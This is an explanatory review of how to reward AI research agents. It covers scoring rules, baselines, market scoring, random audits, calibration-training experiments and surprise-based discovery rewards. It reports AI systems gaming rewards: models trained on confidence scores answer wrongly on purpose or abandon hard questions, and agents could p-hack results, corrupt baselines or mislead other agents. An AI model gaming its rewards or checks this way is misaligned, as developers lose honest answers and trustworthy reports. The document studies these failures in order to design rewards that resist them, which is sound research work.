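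A third mistake is to rank agents by their average improvement. Sempere and Lawsen consider a forecaster who knows that an event won't happen when the crowd gives it a 5% chance. She can improve on the crowd only slightly, so she keeps this useful fact to herself because answering may lower her average. The problem disappears if her goal is to maximize her total improvement instead.

Evaluators of AI forecasters already subtract baselines. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses an adjusted Brier score that, on questions with a prediction market, subtracts the squared error of the market price. The adjustment stops a system from looking good merely because its questions were easy.

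### Forecasting the test instead of the truth

Real checks make errors, and a developer who ignores them will reward the agent for nothing. Suppose the developer compares the agent's forecast of the assay's result with a baseline probability that the claim is true. The agent picks a claim with a baseline of one in a million and reports 5%, because the assay passes false claims that often. It earns about 0.49 nats per claim on average without knowing anything new about the claim, and it earns more if the claim is even less likely.

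The remedy is to have the baseline and the agent both forecast the assay's result. A claim that is true with probability *t* has a 0.05 + 0.75*t* chance of a positive result. For the absurd claim, the baseline forecast is then 5%, so the agent earns nothing by also forecasting 5%.

The panel's 2% probability that the gout drug works implies a 6.5% chance of a positive assay. After one positive result, the agent believes that the drug has a 25% chance of working, so a second assay has a 23% chance of being positive. On average, the agent gains 0.15 nats by reporting 23% and loses 1.09 by reporting 90%. Subtracting 0.05 from the forecast and dividing the result by 0.75 gives the probability that the drug works.

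Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, describes the general problem that proper scores favour good forecasts of the observation over good forecasts of the truth when observations contain errors. Ferro proposes a corrected score that estimates what the forecaster would have received against the truth, but calculating it requires knowing the test's error rates.

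The choice of test can change which forecaster looks better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared forecasts of record heat in 2022. Two standard datasets of past weather contained 622,799 and 795,818 local records, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models clearly beat a physics-based system when judged against the second dataset, but the results were mixed against the first. After a correction based on Ferro's, the AI models came out ahead on both. Wessel and colleagues warn that the correction becomes unreliable when a test's two error rates add up to nearly 100%.

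None of this works if the agent can influence the result. An agent could forecast a 99% chance of a positive finding and then try analyses until it got one. This p-hacking would earn it 2.72 nats against a baseline of 6.5%. Someone else has to run the test, or the agent has to commit to a single analysis beforehand.

### What an experiment is worth in advance

The same mathematics can value an experiment before anyone runs it. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) proposed a measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. The measure compares the probabilities before and after each possible result and averages the information gain over the results.

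The first assay of the gout drug has two possible results. A positive result has a 6.5% chance and would raise the probability that the drug works from 2% to 25%, an information gain of 0.42 nats. A negative result has a 93.5% chance and would lower that probability to 0.4%, a gain of 0.009 nats. The average gain, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.036 nats. Each gain is the Bayesian surprise of that result, so expected information gain is average Bayesian surprise.

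A short derivation on the forum LessWrong, *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, shows that learning an experiment's result raises a forecaster's expected log score by exactly the expected information gain. An agent rewarded this way would therefore rank experiments as Lindley did, provided that someone eventually learns whether the claim is true. If the agent's score depends on a second noisy assay instead, running the first assay raises its score by only 0.011 nats on average, because noise in the second assay hides the rest of what the agent learned.

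This ranking doesn't favour bold hypotheses. The same assay, applied to a hypothesis with a 50% chance of being true, has an expected gain of 0.33 nats, about nine times as much as for the gout drug. A positive result would raise the hypothesis's probability to 94%, a gain of 0.47 nats. A positive result for the gout drug would yield a similar gain but is far less likely. An agent that earned only information credit would spend most of its time on hypotheses with roughly even odds. It would take on a long shot if it had information that the baseline didn't reflect, or if the developer gave extra credit for that question.

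### Several agents on one claim

When many agents work on the same claim, rewarding each for its distance from the original baseline would count the same information repeatedly. The economist Robin Hanson's solution is the market scoring rule, introduced in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003). Anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. When the outcome is known, each participant receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced.

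For example, suppose a panel starts with a 5% forecast that a claim will pass, one agent moves the forecast to 60%, and a second moves it to 90%. If the claim passes, the first agent earns 2.48 nats and the second earns 0.41. If it fails, the first loses 0.86 and the second loses 1.39. A third agent that repeats the 90% forecast gets nothing in either case, so agents aren't rewarded for copying another agent's discovery.

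The middle reports cancel out, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the first forecast and the last. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that a sponsor who starts the market at her own belief can put a ceiling on the expected cost. The ceiling is the entropy of that belief, a measure of how uncertain it is. For a 5% forecast, it is 0.20 nats, however many agents take part. (On a single claim she could pay as much as 3 nats, if the agents became certain of it and it passed.)

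The guarantee of honesty assumes that each participant considers only the current report. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study in which AI agents traded in such markets, states that a risk-neutral trader who considers only the current round will move the price to its own belief. A trader who can come back later might gain by misleading the others first and then correcting them. Developers can avoid this by letting each agent report only once.

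### Who sets the baseline

Because the agent's reward is the distance between its belief and the baseline, the agent gains as much from a bad baseline as from a good discovery. If a claim has a 5% chance of passing and the panel carelessly puts it at 0.1%, an agent that reports 5% earns 0.15 nats, as much as the honest forecast for the gout drug earned after a successful assay.

An agent might also make the baseline worse on purpose. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster could open puppet accounts and enter terrible forecasts to improve her score relative to the crowd. A research agent could do something similar if the panel included copies of the same model. A baseline from a fixed AI model would be harder to corrupt this way, but the agent could learn during training which kinds of claim that model misjudges.

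Even with an honest panel, an agent can earn a reward without adding information if the developer sets the baseline by averaging the panelists' scores instead of their forecasts. Suppose two panelists put a claim at 2% and 40%. An agent that knows nothing can report the average, 21%, and its Brier loss will be 0.036 lower than the panelists' average loss whether the claim passes or fails. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average forecast never does worse than the panelists' average score, and does better whenever the panelists disagree. Using the pooled forecast of 21% as the baseline removes this reward.

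An agent can again earn free income if it adds details that the assay doesn't test and the panel lowers the claim's probability for each one. The panel therefore needs to see the exact test and forecast its result, without seeing the agent's evidence. Paying the panelists by a proper scoring rule would give them a reason to forecast carefully.

### Paying more for claims that matter

A nat of information about a muscle-wasting treatment is worth more than a nat about the color of the assay plates. The developer can multiply the reward by a weight for importance, and honest reporting will still maximize the agent's expected reward as long as the weight is fixed before the outcome is known. A weight of ten would make the gout-drug assay slightly more attractive than the same assay on a toss-up. Someone still has to judge importance, and agents may learn to exaggerate the importance of their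 questions, but they can't raise the weight by overstating their results.

When the weight on a score depends on the outcome, agents gain by exaggerating, as in the forecaster's dilemma. For example, if a developer doubles all rewards and penalties on claims that pass, an agent that thinks a claim has a 25% chance of passing does best by reporting 40%.

Choosing which questions to score can have a similar effect. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of AI forecasters in simulated worlds, notes that selecting questions by their true probabilities can penalise good forecasters. If the selection spreads those probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, a forecaster who doesn't know about the selection can lose to one who always says 50%. Selecting by something the forecaster can see, such as the type of question, doesn't cause this problem.

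Many research results are quantities, and a developer may care only about large values. Suppose slowing muscle wasting by less than 30% has no medical value. The agent can state a probability distribution for the size of the effect, and the developer can turn it into yes-or-no forecasts of whether the effect exceeds 30%, 31%, 32% and so on. A threshold-weighted score adds up the Brier losses for these forecasts and leaves out thresholds below 30%. It remains proper because the developer applies it to every drug, including those that turn out to do nothing. An agent that predicts large effects for every drug therefore takes heavy losses on the drugs that fail.

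Wessel and colleagues used this method to score 2022 forecasts of extreme heat, with thresholds based on the weather of 1979–2017. For forecasts three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 22–24% better than the physics-based system at every threshold, from fairly hot days to records. Statisticians disagree about how much the weighting helps. Simulations by Lerch and colleagues cast doubt on whether weighted scores identify the better forecaster more reliably than ordinary scores. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that they can, for example when a forecast is good in the region of interest and poor elsewhere.

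### Claims that nobody tests

Every payment described so far requires an outcome, but laboratories can't test everything, and they will usually test the claims that look most promising. This brings back the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a laboratory tests only claims to which the agent assigns a reported probability of 50% or higher, and pays nothing for the others. An agent that believes a claim is 40% likely, against a baseline of 5%, earns nothing if it reports 40%. If it reports 50%, the claim is tested and the agent expects to earn 0.54 nats.

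Random audits can remove the incentive to exaggerate. The laboratory also tests a random tenth of the claims reported below 50%, and multiplies the payments and losses on those by ten. An honest report of 40% then earns 0.56 nats on average, slightly more than the exaggerated one. Economists call this a decision scoring rule. It works because every claim might be tested, and dividing the score by the probability of a test makes the expected payment the same as if the laboratory had tested everything. Audits also let an agent earn something for showing that a popular idea is probably wrong, because the laboratory would otherwise never test a claim with a low report.

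Auditing only some claims makes the reward noisier. In this example, an audited claim adds 20.8 nats to the reward if it passes and subtracts 4.6 if it fails. With one audit per thousand claims, these amounts would be a hundred times larger, and a training algorithm would need far more examples to learn from them.

Some claims can't be tested, or can't be tested for decades. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose a market that settles such questions using evidence its traders submit. Once enough evidence has accumulated, the market picks an answer at random, with better odds for answers that more of the evidence supports. They prove that a trader can gain only a small amount by withholding evidence or misreporting a belief. The proof does not cover fabricated evidence, which a separate verification step handles by having a language model judge each submission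 and letting other traders stake money to dispute it.

Another approach, peer prediction, pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's reports. Hossain and colleagues considered it for checking evidence, but found that its guarantees don't carry over straightforwardly when the same agents both trade and verify. Peer prediction is also harder to use with research agents, since copies of one model may agree only because they share the same mistakes.

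### Limiting losses and paying for effort

Under the log score, an agent that reports 100% for a claim that turns out to be false loses an infinite amount, which training can't use. Capping the loss fixes this, but it gives the agent the same limited liability as the hedge-fund manager, so the agent can gain by overstating its confidence. With a baseline of 5% and losses capped at 1 nat, an agent that thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true expects 1.40 nats from reporting 100% and only 1.14 from reporting 60%.

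Limiting the probabilities the agent can report is safer. If it can report only 1% to 99%, its loss at this baseline can't exceed 4.55 nats, and reporting honestly is still its best strategy for any belief within that range.

A developer could also use the Brier score, which is bounded. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the score is one part of a larger reward, an unbounded score can reward an agent for deliberately answering wrongly. If an honest agent moves a claim's probability from a baseline *b* to *p*, its expected Brier gain is (*p* − *b*)². Raising a claim from 0.1% to 10% therefore earns about the same as raising one from 45% to 55%. Under the log score, the first earns 18 times as much as the second. A developer who wants early evidence for unlikely ideas therefore has a reason to prefer the log score, even though it is unbounded.

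Developers want an agent to investigate as well as report honestly, because an agent can honestly report that it hasn't looked. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies an expert who can improve a forecast, at a cost, by flipping a coin of unknown bias a few more times. Every strictly proper scoring rule leads the expert to report the final belief truthfully, but the number of flips the expert makes depends on the rule.

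Raising the payment per nat buys more effort. If the agent has to cover the $20,000 cost of the gout-drug assay, and someone will eventually learn whether the drug works, the assay breaks even at about $560,000 per nat. The same assay on a toss-up breaks even at about $60,000 per nat. Any price between the two would fund the assay on the toss-up but not the one on the gout drug, unless the developer gave the gout drug a larger weight.

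## Experiments that train models to state their confidence

In theory, an agent that is rewarded for each success and loses nothing for a failure should make every claim it can, while an agent rewarded by a proper scoring rule should do best by stating its true confidence. Researchers have tested both predictions by training language models, mostly on short questions with known answers.

### Rewarding correct answers alone

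The usual reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance, so the claiming threshold is zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that benchmarks add to the pressure to guess, because developers use benchmark scores to decide which models and methods to keep. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

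On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy alone would favor o4-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt told the models to guess every time, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

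A stated penalty should have the opposite effect. If an error loses three times the points that a correct answer earns, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. They worded the penalty as 75% credit for declining, which creates the same incentive. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of three and nine times the reward, all four would still have scored higher by declining every question.

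These were finished models, so the tests could not isolate the effect of a training reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained small models under many different rewards. One dataset was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require a model to combine facts from several supplied passages. Tan and colleagues removed two passages at random, so the text no longer contained some of the answers. Before training, Google's Gemma 4 E2B declined 42% of the hard questions, answered 9% correctly and got 49% wrong. After training with a reward for correctness alone, it declined fewer than 1%, answered 17% correctly and got 83% wrong. (The training also included a supervised stage, which may explain part of the change.)

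The effect on stated confidence is less clear. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on their modified version of HotpotQA. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers when answers are grouped by confidence. On HotpotQA, rewarding correctness reduced the error from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose closer to the model's stated confidence, which had been far too high from the start. On six datasets it had not been trained on, accuracy hardly changed and the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The trained model gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90–100%, and on HotpotQA its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

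*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) made similar comparisons with three models. Across the seven comparisons in the two papers, training for correctness increased calibration error on unfamiliar tasks by 0 to 0.14. This reward therefore doesn't fix overconfidence on new tasks and sometimes makes it worse.

### Adding a score for confidence

Damani and colleagues propose Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier loss from the usual reward. For each question, the model reasons, gives an answer, analyzes where it might have gone wrong, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. An automatic check marks the answer. The reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is correct and −*q*² if it is wrong.

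Because the Brier score is proper, the model does best by stating its real chance of being right, *p*. It then earns, on average,

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The table shows the results after training on 20,000 HotpotQA questions.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
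|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that judges the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. Results were similar with training on 15,000 mathematics problems, where RLCR cut the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 and matched the accuracy of training for correctness (72.7% against 72.9%).

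The reward accounts for most of this improvement. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error rose only to 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis.

The error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, however, because it means that stated confidence differed from the actual success rate by an average of 21 percentage points. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. The second model in the table, which only judged the first model's answers, did almost as well on unfamiliar questions, so a developer could get much of the benefit without changing how the agent learns.

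The loss in accuracy also varies. When Lee and Lee trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, it reached 52.1% accuracy with RLCR and 59.5% with the correctness reward. Their alternative method, which also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning, recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. The method's calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for RLCR.

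### When giving up pays better than trying

Forecasters protect their Brier scores by choosing easy questions. A model that writes its own answers can make any question easy by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. If the reward is only a Brier or log score, this strategy earns the maximum reward.

Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and continued training it using only the Brier score as the reward. The model soon produced empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and both its accuracy and its calibration error fell to zero. A developer who checked only calibration would have thought the training had succeeded.

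Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. They set three conditions:

- *f* rises with confidence and *g* falls.
- For any chance *p* of being right, the expected reward *p f*(*c*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*c*) is highest when *c* = *p*. This is properness.
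- The expected reward of an honest model, *p f*(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*p*), rises with *p*, so the model always gains by improving its chance of being right.

They prove that properness implies the weaker form of the first condition, in which *f* never falls and *g* never rises. For a proper reward, the third condition then requires only that a correct answer earn at least as much as a wrong one as confidence approaches zero.

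RLCR only just avoids rewarding a wrong answer more than a correct one. With a weight *k* on the Brier loss, a correct answer at zero confidence earns 1 − *k* and a wrong one earns 0, so the two are equal at RLCR's weight of 1. At a weight of 2, the correct answer earns −1, and a model with little confidence can earn more on average by answering wrongly on purpose. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence always earns 0.

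| Chance of being right | Correctness plus Brier, weight 1 | Correctness plus Brier, weight 2 | Correctness plus log score, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50% with a Brier weight of 2, or above about 65% with a log weight of 1.

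Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B under each reward. These are the shares of correct answers on their modified HotpotQA.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 1 | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 2 | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness plus log score, weight 1 | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier or log score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

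As the theory predicts, the model gave up most often on the hard questions, typically by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. This is the opposite of making long-shot claims. If the penalty on its confidence is too heavy, an agent gains by abandoning any question it would probably get wrong, and in research those are often the questions most worth asking. A developer might well choose the heavier penalty in the hope of making the agent more honest. The agent's stated confidence would still be honest, but its answers to those questions would be useless.

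The hacking did not appear in every case where the theory allows it. On hard problems from the Big-Math dataset, the model answered about a third correctly, and raising the Brier weight to 2 barely changed its accuracy. On another mathematics dataset, DeepMath, the same weight reduced accuracy to zero even on easy problems. Gemma 4 E2B lost accuracy under the Brier weight of 2 but not under the log score. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with the log score and saw no hacking, but accuracy fell to zero in a simple guessing task where the prompt mentioned that the model could give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Hacking may depend partly on whether the model happens to find the exploit during training.

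Developers can still use the log score if they give it a small weight and limit how low the stated confidence can go. Tan and colleagues used a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum confidence of about 0.5%. At that minimum, a correct answer earns about as much as a wrong one, so the model has nothing to gain by failing on purpose. With these settings, accuracy on the hard questions was 21%, the same as under the correctness reward. With a weight of 1, the minimum confidence would have to be about 27%, too high for an agent to report that an idea is a long shot.

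Even a reward that meets all three conditions may give a model little incentive to attempt hard questions. With a Brier weight of 1, a model that attempts a question with a 10% chance of success and states that confidence honestly earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0.10 under the correctness reward. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with that weight, it declined 25% of the hard questions, compared with 6% under the correctness reward. It answered slightly fewer correctly (19% against 21%) and far fewer wrongly (56% against 73%). That is probably a good tradeoff for a system that answers factual questions, but it might not be for an agent whose job is to investigate unlikely ideas.

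The shape of the penalty also affects learning. One reward that meets the conditions gives *c* for a correct answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, which penalises overconfidence much more than underconfidence. On easy DeepMath problems, Qwen 2.5 3B reached 33% accuracy when trained with this reward, compared with 53% when trained with the correctness reward. Tan and colleagues suggest that such rewards favour low-confidence responses early in training, and that these are less often right, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from.

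Some failures were unrelated to incentives. In a few early runs, the model's average confidence settled near 10%, even when it wrote that a source directly supported its answer. It was probably using the 0–100 scale as if it ran from 0 to 10, and training then reinforced the mistake. When Tan and colleagues repeated those runs, the problem mostly disappeared.

### Forecasting real experiments

Unlike the answer to a trivia or mathematics question, the result of an experiment can change when someone repeats it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict real biological results. Their data came from a large study that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disturb genes in cells and measured how the activity of other genes changed. For each disturbed gene and measured effect, the model stated the probability, from 1% to 99%, that the effect would be strong.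 Its reward was the log score, a proper scoring rule.

The model's calibration depended on the training algorithm. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model became badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.29 on genes it had not seen in training. Under two other common algorithms, the error was 0.04 or less. All the models were right 67–68% of the time when the researchers counted any forecast above 50% as a yes, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence.

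The cause was the way GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an effect occurs 70% of the time and the model tries two forecasts, 85% and 95%. Under the log score, the 95% forecast scores 0.11 higher than the 85% forecast when the effect occurs and 1.10 lower when it doesn't, so it scores 0.25 lower on average. With only two forecasts in the group, dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The 95% forecast scores higher 70% of the time, so training pushes the model toward it.

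This division makes a proper score reward exaggeration, much as the contest between two forecasters did. In a simulation with known probabilities, Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO drove forecasts to 99% for every type of event that was more likely than not and to 1% for all others. Removing the division fixed the problem in both the simulation and the gene data. Damani et al. and Tan et al. also left it out, so their good results depend on that choice as well as on the reward. A developer who adopts a proper scoring rule therefore needs to check how the training algorithm changes the score before the model learns from it.

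The gene experiment is the closest of these studies to a research agent's work, but the model only had to make a single forecast. The researchers chose the questions, and other scientists had already run the tests. The trained models were also small, with at most about eight billion parameters. None of them could pick a topic, repeat an analysis until it gave the desired result, or choose which findings to report. The experiments show that a reward can change how honestly a model states its confidence in a single answer, but an agent that controls its own research has these other ways to raise its score.

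Choice of topic matters because calibration depends on the mix of questions. Bereket and Leskovec balanced their data so that half of the pairs showed a strong effect. Suppose the model learned from this mix that a certain pattern of evidence means a 70% chance of a strong effect. If an agent applied that lesson to hypotheses of which only 5% are true, the same evidence would justify a probability of about 11%. An agent that was perfectly calibrated in training could therefore make long-shot claims when it moved to bolder hypotheses, unless it had also learned to adjust for how often such hypotheses are true.

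## Experiments with surprise and novelty as rewards

A research agent that chooses its own experiments needs a way to tell which ones are worth running. Reinforcement-learning researchers faced this problem long before language models, when they wanted software agents to explore unfamiliar environments without instructions. An early solution was to reward an agent for observations it failed to predict.

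In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known flaw in this solution, the "noisy TV" problem. Nobody can predict the next frame of random static on a television, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors can watch static forever. The standard response, which coauthor Jürgen Schmidhuber helped develop, is to reward learning progress, the rate at which the agent's errors shrink.

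Suppose an agent can watch either coin tosses or a machine that alternates between heads and tails, and its reward is the Brier loss of its own forecasts. It starts by forecasting 50% for both, so it receives 0.25 each time. Once it learns the machine's pattern, its reward there drops to zero, but it still gets 0.25 for every coin toss. If the reward is instead the drop in loss, the agent gets a total of 0.25 from the machine and nothing from the coin. Later researchers rewarded expected information gain, which has the same effect.

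For a research agent, the equivalent of the television is a noisy experiment. An analysis of a dozen patients can give a different result every time, and a reward for unexpected results gives the agent a reason to keep running such analyses. Bayesian surprise avoids this in principle, because it measures how much a result changes the observer's beliefs. Someone who knows that a coin is fair doesn't change her mind when it lands heads. But this works only if the observer gives weak evidence little weight, and in AutoDiscovery, the main experiment with this reward, the observer is a language model.

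### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a dataset and no research question. Copies of a language model in different roles propose an analysis, predict its result (the hypothesis), write and run the code, and check whether the code followed the plan.

To measure surprise, the system shows a model the hypothesis alone and asks whether it is true or false. The answers vary, so it asks *n* times (30 times with GPT-4o, the main model in the study). It then asks another *n* times with the experiment's results in the prompt.

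The system represents the model's belief as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. If *k* of the first *n* answers are "true", the distribution has parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*, and its mean is (1 + *k*)/(2 + *n*). The system then pools the *n* later answers with these. If *k*′ of the later answers are "true", the new parameters are 1 + *k* + *k*′ and 1 + 2*n* − *k* − *k*′. The Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the second distribution from the first.

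Suppose the model answers "true" in two of ten samples before the experiment and in all ten samples after it. Its belief moves from Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 0.25, to Beta(13, 9), with a mean of 0.59. The divergence between the two distributions is 3.16 nats.

The original search used a binary reward instead of this number. A hypothesis earned 1 if the mean belief reached or crossed 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This rule gives odd results for some shifts, as these cases with ten samples show.

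| "True" before | "True" after | Mean belief before | Mean belief after | Divergence (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 3.16 | 1 |
| 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 4.71 | 0 |

The reward is zero for the largest change in belief in the table and full for a small change on a nearly even question. A hypothesis that the model unanimously rejects beforehand earns the reward only if the model unanimously accepts it afterward. The reward therefore discourages bold hypotheses, although the word "surprise" suggests the opposite. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced it with a reward proportional to the shift in mean belief. The last case in the table has the largest shift of the three, at 0.37.

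The hypotheses form a tree, in which each new one grows out of an earlier one and the prompt includes the experiments and results along that branch. To decide where to grow next, the system gives each branch a score:

share of surprises so far + *C* √(2 ln *M* / *m*).

Here *m* is the number of visits to the branch, *M* is the number of visits to its parent, and *C* is a constant that controls how much the system explores. With *C* at 1, a branch with 6 surprises in 20 visits scores 0.86. A neighbouring branch with no surprises in 2 visits scores 1.76, so the system tries it next. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, is also used in programs that play Go.

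Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioral science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It produced 5–29% more surprises than four simpler searches and came first on 17 of the datasets. But with o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, it did no better than a greedy search that always expanded the most rewarding branch.

### Surprising results that may not be true

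People found many of the same results surprising. Agarwal and colleagues pooled 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets and had three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field rate each one. Average human surprise was 0.67 for hypotheses found with Bayesian surprise as the reward. The researchers also tried three rewards based on asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, which gave averages of only 0.11, 0.15 and 0.21, respectively. Measuring whether the model's answers changed was evidently a much better way to find hypotheses that surprise people than asking for its opinion. People's ratings of interest and usefulness hardly differed among the four rewards.

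The raters did not check the analyses, however. Each person rated 20 hypotheses for plausibility, usefulness and interest, taking a median of 20 minutes for the whole set. The study therefore supports the claim that AutoDiscovery detects unexpected results, but it provides little evidence about whether those results are correct.

Two of the paper's authors checked 175 experiments from one dataset. They judged 98.6% of the experiments to be valid tests of their hypotheses and 98.0% to be faithfully carried out by the code. This is good evidence that the agent ran the analyses it described, at least on that dataset. But a faithful analysis can still produce a false positive, and the paper reports no attempt to replicate the surprising findings in new data.

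The reward doesn't correct for testing 500 hypotheses on one dataset. If all of them were false and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about 25 would pass. The instructions also encourage the agent to analyze subsets of the data, which makes the samples smaller and the results noisier. For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues wrote a simple program that could run standard tests on up to a million subgroups in under ten minutes. It found an average of 109 surprises after they removed duplicates. An agent could therefore collect surprises just by trying many analyses of the same data.

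Negative results carry a similar risk. More of AutoDiscovery's surprises moved the model from believing a hypothesis to doubting it than the reverse. Agents rarely propose that an effect is absent, so an analysis that misses a real effect can easily count as a surprise. Tests on small subgroups miss real effects especially often.

Such errors earn a reward more often when the model's beliefs shift too easily in response to results, as GPT-4o's did. Its initial belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. After Agarwal and colleagues added 25 supporting and 25 contradicting statements to the prompt, its belief fell to 0.51, as if it had started with no opinion. Pooling the answers from before and after partly corrects this, giving 0.74 in the same example. But pooling gives a set of answers the same weight whether the data came from 80 people or 80,000. A weak analysis that leads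 the model to answer "true" ten times out of ten therefore earns the same reward as a strong analysis that does so.

The noisy TV problem could return this way. The agent would earn a reward every time noise led a credulous observer to update its beliefs, though a skeptical observer would ignore most of the noise. Agarwal and colleagues did not test how many of their surprises came from noise. One way to find out would be to shuffle one column of each dataset, which destroys its real relationships with the other columns, and count the surprises that remain.

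### Surprises that earlier results already implied

AutoDiscovery also measured every surprise against the model's original beliefs, ignoring what the search had already found. If one analysis shows that an effect is absent in women and a later one shows that it is absent in women over forty, both could count as surprises. Hanson's market scoring rule avoids rewarding the same information twice by scoring each forecast against the one before it.

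Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured the double-counting. For runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, they asked the model again for its prior belief in each hypothesis, this time with the 25 most similar earlier findings in the prompt. The average number of surprises per run fell from 85.1 to 53.3, a net drop of 37%. The earlier findings eliminated 53.5% of the original surprises, but they also misled the model on other hypotheses, which created new surprises equal to 16% of the original number.

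Human experts found somewhat less repetition. They judged that earlier results would have been informative for 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience (30%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%).

Changing the reward to measure surprise against the updated beliefs made almost no difference to the number of surprises that still counted as surprising by that measure. A likely reason is that the reward only influenced which branch the search expanded. Within the branch, the system picked at random from hypotheses it had already written.

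The follow-up therefore changed the search to discard a candidate if earlier findings shift the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, since its result is probably predictable by then. From the rest, the search picks the candidate least similar to those already tested. It also removes near-duplicates during the run. Together these changes produced 31% more surprises by the updated measure, about 41 more per run of 500 hypotheses.

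Much of the improvement came from removing duplicates. The full method produced only 13% more than an ordinary search that also removed them. The filter and the final score also used the same model and the same method of retrieving earlier findings, which may have inflated the result. Even so, the experiment suggests that a better reward achieves little if it barely affects the agent's choices.

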